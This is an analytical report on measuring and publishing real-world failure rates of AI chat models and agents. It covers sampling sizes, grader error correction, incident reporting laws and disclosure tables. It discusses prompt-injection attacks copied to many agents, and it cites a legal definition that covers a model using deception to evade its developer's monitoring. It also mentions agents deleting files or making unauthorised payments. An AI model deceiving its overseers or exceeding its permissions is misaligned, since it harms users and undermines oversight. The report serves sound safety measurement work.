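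A similar system for AI agents would forecast a rather than s. EPSS estimates how likely attackers are to exploit a flaw at all, not how often they will do so or whether a particular company's defences will hold. It also relies on a public catalogue of distinct flaws and on millions of recorded attacks. Prompt injection has no comparable catalogue, and attackers can exploit one weakness in a model with countless wordings. Prompt injections on the web follow a small number of templates, so a forecaster could start by tracking how quickly each template spreads. That would help with copied attacks but not with an attack written for one target.

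### When one success can be copied

An expected number of compromises doesn't show whether they happen one at a time or all at once. Anthropic notes that an attacker can send the same email to a thousand inboxes and, if it works, compromise every agent that summarises one of them. An average of one compromise a day could mean one on most days, or a thousand on a single day about once every two years and nine months. In the second case, a laboratory that monitored its agents for a year would have about a 69% chance of seeing no compromises.

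Real attacks are unlikely to be so all-or-nothing, but their successes do cluster. In the browser test without safeguards, all 29 successful attacks on Fable 5.1 were in 10 of the 110 scenarios. The success rate was 2.64% overall but 29% in those ten scenarios. An attacker who found one of those scenarios and sent the same attack to a thousand similar agents could expect about 290 compromises, rather than the 26 expected from the overall rate.

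Copying is already common on the web, where Khodayari and colleagues found one template on 1,018 different hosts. Copying also makes defence easier, because blocking a single template can stop many attacks. But the remaining attacks could be the more carefully written ones, so compromises might fall by less than the number of attacks does.

When attackers copy an attack, the number of agents they compromise depends heavily on how quickly the developer responds. Suppose an attack works half the time and people send it to 10,000 agents a day. If the developer takes three days to block it, the attackers compromise 15,000 agents. If it takes three hours, they compromise about 625. A red team can estimate the 50% success rate in advance, but estimating the delay would require a rehearsal of the response or records of earlier incidents.

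## What usage data would laboratories need to collect and publish?

Most of the methods described so far require data on real use that only the company running an agent can collect. For example, the stratified formula requires the share of each kind of task, and an estimate for attacks requires the share of tasks in which the agent encounters an attack. Tunctürk and colleagues' method uses test results for each agent, a log of use (or an assumed operational profile), and the system's rules for combining its agents' work. A laboratory normally has the test results and the rules already, so it would only need to collect the log.

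### What to record about each task

| Field | What to record | Why it matters |
|---|---|---|
| Exposure | Completed tasks, turns and tool calls | These are the denominators of the failure rates |
| Kind of task | A category that depends only on the request and its setting | The stratified formula needs the share of each kind |
| Permissions and tools | What the agent can read, change, send or spend | The same mistake can be harmless with read-only access and costly with a bank account |
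| Human approval | How many actions people reviewed, and how many they rejected | Reviewers stop some bad actions before they do harm |
| Safeguards | Which filters and monitors were active, and what they blocked | Many red-team tests run without them |
| Attack attempts | Tasks in which the agent met an attack, including attacks that failed | A red team can measure how often attacks succeed but not how common they are |
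| Failure mode and severity | The cause, the cost, and whether anyone could undo the damage | Each failure mode has its own acceleration factor, and expected harm depends on cost |
| Version | The model, system prompt and surrounding software, with dates | A failure rate applies to one version |

A laboratory has to record these fields for a sample of all tasks, not only for the failures. Suppose an agent could edit files in 95% of its tasks, and 80 of its 100 known failures happened in those tasks. The failure rate was then almost five times as high in the tasks where it couldn't edit files. A laboratory that recorded only the failures would miss this and might restrict editing.

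A laboratory also has to be able to recognise the categories in a log. Tunctürk and colleagues' case study divided chemicals into two strata, those with one official hazard statement and those with several. A user's request doesn't contain the number of hazard statements, so a laboratory sorting a real log this way would need a substitute, such as the size of the molecule.

Combining all the fields produces too many groups to estimate a failure rate reliably for each. Ten kinds of task, four levels of permission, three levels of approval and two safeguard settings make 240 combinations. If 700,000 sampled tasks were split evenly among them, each group would contain about 2,900 tasks and, at a failure rate of 10 per 100,000, an average of 0.3 failures. A laboratory should therefore record every field but publish rates only for a few broad groups.

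A laboratory can find out which data to improve first by varying each input to the calculation. When Tunctürk and colleagues let the share of chemicals with one hazard statement vary from 5% to 35%, instead of fixing it at 20%, the range for the voting system's failure rate widened from 2.6 to 3.8 percentage points. Most of the uncertainty came from the test evidence, so more testing would have narrowed the range more than a better log. A better log could help more for the office agent in the earlier examples, because its failure rate depends heavily on the share of tasks with hostile content.

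### How many tasks to sample

The precision of a measured failure rate depends mainly on how many failures the sample contains. To estimate the rate to within a fraction e of its value at 95% confidence, a laboratory needs about (1.96/e)² failures. That is about 96 failures for a 20% margin and 384 for a 10% margin.

| True rate per 100,000 tasks | Tasks needed for a 50% margin | For a 20% margin | For a 10% margin |
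|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 15,000 | 96,000 | 384,000 |
| 10 | 154,000 | 960,000 | 3.8 million |
| 1 | 1.5 million | 9.6 million | 38 million |

The same numbers apply to the shares in the operational profile. If 1 task in 100,000 contains an attack, measuring that share to within 20% takes nearly ten million tasks.

Detecting a change from one model to the next can take large samples too. With n tasks from each model, a laboratory has about an 80% chance of detecting the difference between rates r₁ and r₂, at the usual 5% significance level, if

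n ≈ 7.84 × (r₁ + r₂) / (r₁ − r₂)²

To detect a rise from 10 to 15 failures per 100,000 tasks, a laboratory needs about 784,000 tasks from each model. With samples of about 200,000, the size Williams and colleagues used for the earlier models, it could reliably detect a 50% increase only in failures that already happen about 39 or more times per 100,000 tasks. Seven of the nine kinds of prohibited content in the Challenging Prompts comparison were rarer than that for GPT-5.2.

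All these figures depend on the assumption that tasks are independent. But tasks from one customer often share instructions and tools, so a single fault in that customer's setup could cause hundreds of failures. A laboratory should sample from many customers and publish how many customers and tasks it sampled.

### Noticing a new kind of failure

A laboratory needs a larger sample to notice an unknown kind of failure than to find an example of a known one. Sheahan and Carroll calculate that a failure with a true rate of about 3 per 100,000 has a 95% chance of appearing at least once in 100,000 conversations. One example may be enough if the grader already has instructions for that failure, but an auditor looking for anything unusual could easily dismiss one strange reply as a fluke.

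This is why Williams and colleagues required ten examples, which gave their audit of about 700,000 conversations a detection threshold of 2.9 per 100,000. They allowed for up to ten new kinds of failure and wanted at most a 5% chance of missing any of them, so the chance of missing each one could be at most 0.5%. A failure meets that limit if it is expected to appear 20 times, as it would at the threshold rate. At half that rate, it would appear ten times on average but would have a 46% chance of appearing fewer than ten times.

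By the same standard, the threshold for a sample of n tasks is about 20/n. A sample of 100,000 tasks gives a threshold of 20 per 100,000, and a threshold of one per million requires 20 million tasks. If the audit recognised only half the examples in the sample, the threshold would double. For the replay of 54,218 Codex tasks in OpenAI's system card for GPT-6 Astra, the threshold would be about 37 per 100,000, so a failure could occur hundreds of times in a million tasks and still go unnoticed. In its summary of deployment simulation, OpenAI rates traditional tests as better for severe risks that are rare in real use.

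### Sampling risky tasks more heavily

A laboratory can lower the threshold for some failures without grading more tasks by sampling more heavily where those failures are more likely. Social media companies do this to measure how often people see content that breaks their rules. Meta's *Prevalence* explains that if violations were more common in Facebook groups than in the main feed, the company would sample views in groups at a higher rate. *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy‑Violating Content with ML‑Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling* (Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues, 2026) describes a method at Pinterest that uses machine learning to help choose the sample and a language model to label it.

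Suppose a classifier marks 1% of an agent's tasks as risky, and the laboratory can grade 100,000 tasks. With a random sample, the detection threshold is 20 failures per 100,000 tasks. If the laboratory instead grades 50,000 risky tasks and 50,000 others, it can detect a new failure that occurs 40 times per 100,000 risky tasks, or 0.4 times per 100,000 tasks overall, which is a fiftyfold improvement. However, the threshold for failures that occur only in unmarked tasks doubles to about 40 per 100,000.

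The split sample also gives a more precise rate for known failures. Suppose the agent fails 10 times per 100,000 tasks, and nine of those failures are in the risky 1%. A random sample of 100,000 tasks would contain about 10 failures, and the split sample about 450. After weighting, the standard error would be about 15% of the rate for the split sample, compared with 32% for the random sample. Most of the remaining uncertainty comes from the ordinary tasks, because there's a 60% chance that the 50,000 in the sample include no failures.

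### When the grader makes mistakes

For rare failures, grader errors can matter far more than sample size. Suppose the true rate is 10 per 100,000 outputs, and a grader catches 90% of failures but wrongly flags 0.1% of good outputs. In 100,000 outputs, it will flag nine real failures and about 100 good outputs, so the laboratory would report about 109 failures, nearly eleven times the true number. If the next model failed twice as often, the reported rate would rise by only 8%, to about 118 per 100,000.

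Epidemiologists have a formula for correcting the results of imperfect diagnostic tests, and it works here too. If m is the measured rate, c is the share of failures that the grader catches, and w is the share of good outputs that it wrongly flags, then

true rate = (m − w) / (c − w)

With m = 0.00109, c = 0.9 and w = 0.001, the formula gives 10 per 100,000, as it should. But the answer depends on a small difference between m and w:

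| Laboratory's estimate of c | Laboratory's estimate of w | Corrected rate per 100,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 0.10% | 10 |
| 80% | 0.10% | 11 |
| 90% | 0.09% | 21 |
| 90% | 0.11% | −1 |

An error of 0.01 percentage points in w can double the corrected rate or make it negative, whereas the rate barely changes if c is off by ten percentage points. Measuring w even that precisely would take about 384,000 good outputs checked by hand, and getting the corrected rate to within 2 per 100,000 would take about 12 million.

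People have much less to read if they check only the outputs the grader flags. In a sample of a million outputs, they would read about 1,090, of which 90 would be real failures. Dividing 90 by the grader's catch rate of 90% gives 100 failures per million, or 10 per 100,000, so w is no longer needed. The catch rate is still hard to measure, because the other 999,000 or so outputs contain only about ten failures that the grader missed. A laboratory could add known failures to the sample and see how many the grader finds, but real failures may be harder to spot than the added ones. People also make mistakes, so Meta may have two people label the same item and a third settle any disagreement.

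OpenAI's graders flagged self-harm content in 3.7 of every 100,000 GPT-5.4 turns, so they can hardly have wrongly flagged more than about 0.004% of good turns, a far lower rate than that of the grader in this example. That doesn't show how many of the roughly 26 flagged turns were real failures, but people could check them all with little work. Williams and colleagues reused graders that OpenAI had validated for its system cards, but they don't publish the graders' error rates.

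The same checks would help with classifiers that count attacks, since their false alarms can also outnumber the real cases.

### Incident reports without exposure counts

Incident reports can reveal dangers that nobody had tested for, but calculating a failure rate also requires data on how much the systems were used. The US road-safety regulator, NHTSA, collects reports of crashes involving automated vehicles but doesn't require companies to report how many vehicles they operate or how far those vehicles travel. Several companies may also report the same crash, so the number of reports can exceed the number of crashes reported.

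A company whose vehicles crash 10 times in one million miles has five times the crash rate of a company whose vehicles crash 40 times in 20 million miles, even though it reports fewer crashes. NHTSA notes that manufacturers hold the information needed for this comparison, and that some provide better data sooner because their vehicles transmit it automatically. Similarly, an AI company with good monitoring would report more incidents than a careless competitor whose agents failed equally often.

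The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) faces these difficulties with medical devices. In *About Manufacturer and User Facility Device Experience (MAUDE) Database*, the FDA warns that its reports alone can't establish how often a problem occurs. Many problems go unreported, some reports are inaccurate, nobody may have verified that the device was the cause, and the agency doesn't know how often people use each device. Adding exposure counts would therefore fix only one of several faults in the data.

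Publishing an exposure count would still be worthwhile, partly because it makes the absence of incidents informative. If a company's agents completed three billion tasks in a year without a serious incident, and any such incident would have come to light, the rule of three puts the rate below about one per billion tasks. Without the count, a clean year could mean that few people used the agents. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS) has asked NHTSA to require standardised reports of miles travelled. California set a precedent by requiring companies testing automated vehicles to report their mileage as well as their crashes.

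### What California and New York require

For AI models, neither California's nor New York's reporting law requires exposure counts. California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), known as SB 53, and New York State Legislature's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* use nearly the same definition of a critical safety incident. It covers:

- death or injury resulting from unauthorised access to a model's parameters, or from their theft or alteration;
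- harm from a catastrophic risk, which means a risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in one incident;
- death or injury caused by loss of control of a model;
- a model's use of deception to get around its developer's controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that materially increases catastrophic risk.

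Under both laws, the reporting form includes the date, why the incident qualifies, a short description, and whether it involved the developer's internal use of the model. It has no field for the number of tasks, users or hours. SB 53 gives developers 15 days to report and, from 1 January 2027, New York's law gives them 72 hours (Pozza, Scott and White, *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*).

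The laws also require large developers to publish information when they release a model, including its intended uses and summaries of their catastrophic-risk assessments. Those documents do not have to include a forecast of the model's failure rate or a later count of failures.

Under these definitions, exposure counts would give a failure rate only for critical safety incidents. An agent that deleted a customer's files or made an unauthorised payment would rarely cause one. To estimate how often such everyday failures happen, a regulator would have to collect reports of less serious harm or require developers to publish failure rates from sampled use.

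The public will also see only part of what developers report. SB 53's reporting section, as reproduced on the legal website Counsel Stack, exempts incident reports from California's public-records law and requires an annual summary with anonymised totals. The first summary is due on 1 January 2027, according to the State of California's *Report Section 22757.13 of the Business and Professions Code*. New York's summaries start a year later and must include any changes to the law that the responsible office recommends. The office could use them to propose exposure counts.

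### What companies publish now

OpenAI has published the most complete comparison of forecast and real failure rates, but it covers chat. For agents, its main published figures come from replays of employees' coding tasks. In September 2026, OpenAI said it had added misalignment monitoring to all external use of GPT-6 Astra that involves tools. OpenAI could use this monitoring to estimate a failure rate for agents deployed outside the company if it also counted the tasks and checked a sample of the alarms. Anthropic has published an upper limit for some kinds of misbehaviour in its own internal use, but per completion rather than per task.

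A few social media companies have published comparable rates for years. *Operationalizing content moderation “accuracy” in the Digital Services Act* (2023) found only three: Facebook, YouTube and Snap. Meta divides the estimated views of violating content by the estimated total views and gives a 95% range. For violations too rare to measure precisely, Meta publishes only an upper limit. It also estimates precision, the share of the content it acted against that broke the rules.

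Meta counts views instead of posts because a post that a million people see does more harm than one that nobody sees. A laboratory could similarly report failures per task, which suit a customer who wants to know how often work goes wrong, or failures weighted by cost, which would be more useful to an insurer. Meta's figures leave out private conversations on Messenger and Instagram Direct. Most work that people give to agents is private, so a laboratory that did the same would have little to measure.

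### Privacy, secrecy and help to attackers

Sheahan and Carroll say laboratories usually can't share private conversations with outside researchers. But a laboratory can publish failure rates without releasing any conversations. Williams and colleagues automatically removed identifying details from conversations before using them, and published only overall rates and statistical comparisons.

Totals can still reveal something about a small group. If only one hospital gives an agent a particular set of tools, the published failure rate for that set is the hospital's own. The laboratory could merge small groups or use differential privacy, which adds random noise to published counts so that they reveal very little about any one person. At one common setting, if each person can add at most one failure, the noise typically changes a count by one or two. That barely affects a count of 400 failures,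 but it could reduce a count of two to zero. If one customer could account for up to 50 failures, hiding that customer would take 50 times as much noise.

None of this lets outsiders check the grading. Sheahan and Carroll propose that laboratories compare private data with open datasets whose users have agreed to publication. Outsiders could then use the open data, knowing roughly how far its results differ from those in real use. The approach has worked much less well for failures related to agents' work, and they call for new public datasets with long sessions and tool use. An auditor could also grade a random sample on the laboratory's own computers and publish only the grader's error rates.

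Companies may not want competitors to know how much people use their products. But calculating a failure rate from a sample requires the sample's size, not total traffic, and Williams and colleagues gave their sample size without disclosing ChatGPT's total traffic. A regulator does need total traffic to interpret incident reports, and a company could provide it in confidence or publish a range. If the range were one to three billion tasks, the incident rate would be uncertain by a factor of three, but that is much better than having no rate. SB 53 and the RAISE Act already let developers remove trade secrets and security-sensitive details from the documents they publish. Developers must explain the removals as far as they safely can and keep the full versions for five years.

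Detailed figures could also help attackers choose a target. The risk is greatest for attack success rates broken down by tool and safeguard, since these could show exactly where an agent is weakest. The risk is much smaller for figures on the number of attacks and on mistakes that happen without an attacker. A laboratory could publish those figures promptly and delay the detailed attack results until it has fixed the weaknesses they reveal. System cards already give attack success rates for named models, so attackers would learn little more from a broad rate measured in real use.

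These objections are good reasons to withhold conversations, exact traffic and some details of attacks, but weak reasons to withhold overall failure rates. Without those rates, outsiders cannot check a company's forecasts. Voluntary publication can also make comparisons between companies misleading, because a company with a sensitive grader will report more failures than one with a poor grader, and a company that publishes nothing may look best. Requiring every large developer to publish the same figures, including the accuracy of its graders, would reduce this problem.

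### A minimum table

To be useful, a publication would need to give at least the forecast rate, the observed rate, the denominator, an uncertainty interval and the grader's accuracy for each kind of failure. Williams and colleagues' results for GPT-5.4 provide most of these figures. We calculated the intervals ourselves, assuming one graded turn per conversation.

| Kind of failure | Forecast per 100,000 turns | Realised rate per 100,000 turns | Turns graded after release | 95% interval for the realised rate | Grader accuracy |
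|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harassment | 36.5 | 63.4 | about 700,000 | 58 to 70 | not published |
| Hate | 25.1 | 39.0 | about 700,000 | 35 to 44 | not published |
| Extremism | 1.3 | 4.6 | about 700,000 | 3.1 to 6.5 | not published |
| Self-harm | 5.5 | 3.7 | about 700,000 | 2.4 to 5.4 | not published |

The intervals cover only random variation in the sample taken after release. Forecasts also come from samples, so they should have their own intervals. A laboratory should report grader accuracy as the share of flagged outputs that people confirmed as failures and the estimated share of failures that the grader caught. Whenever it changes a grader, it should run the old and new versions on the same sample so readers can separate a change in the model from a change in measurement.

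For an agent, the denominator would be completed tasks, with separate rows for broad levels of permission and human approval. OpenAI has already replayed Codex work to forecast how often GPT-6 Astra will severely misbehave, and its estimate is 63 per 100,000 tasks. We calculate a 95% interval of about 43 to 88. To complete that row with an observed rate, OpenAI would have to apply the same grader to a random sample of Astra's real coding tasks and have people check the tasks it flagged.
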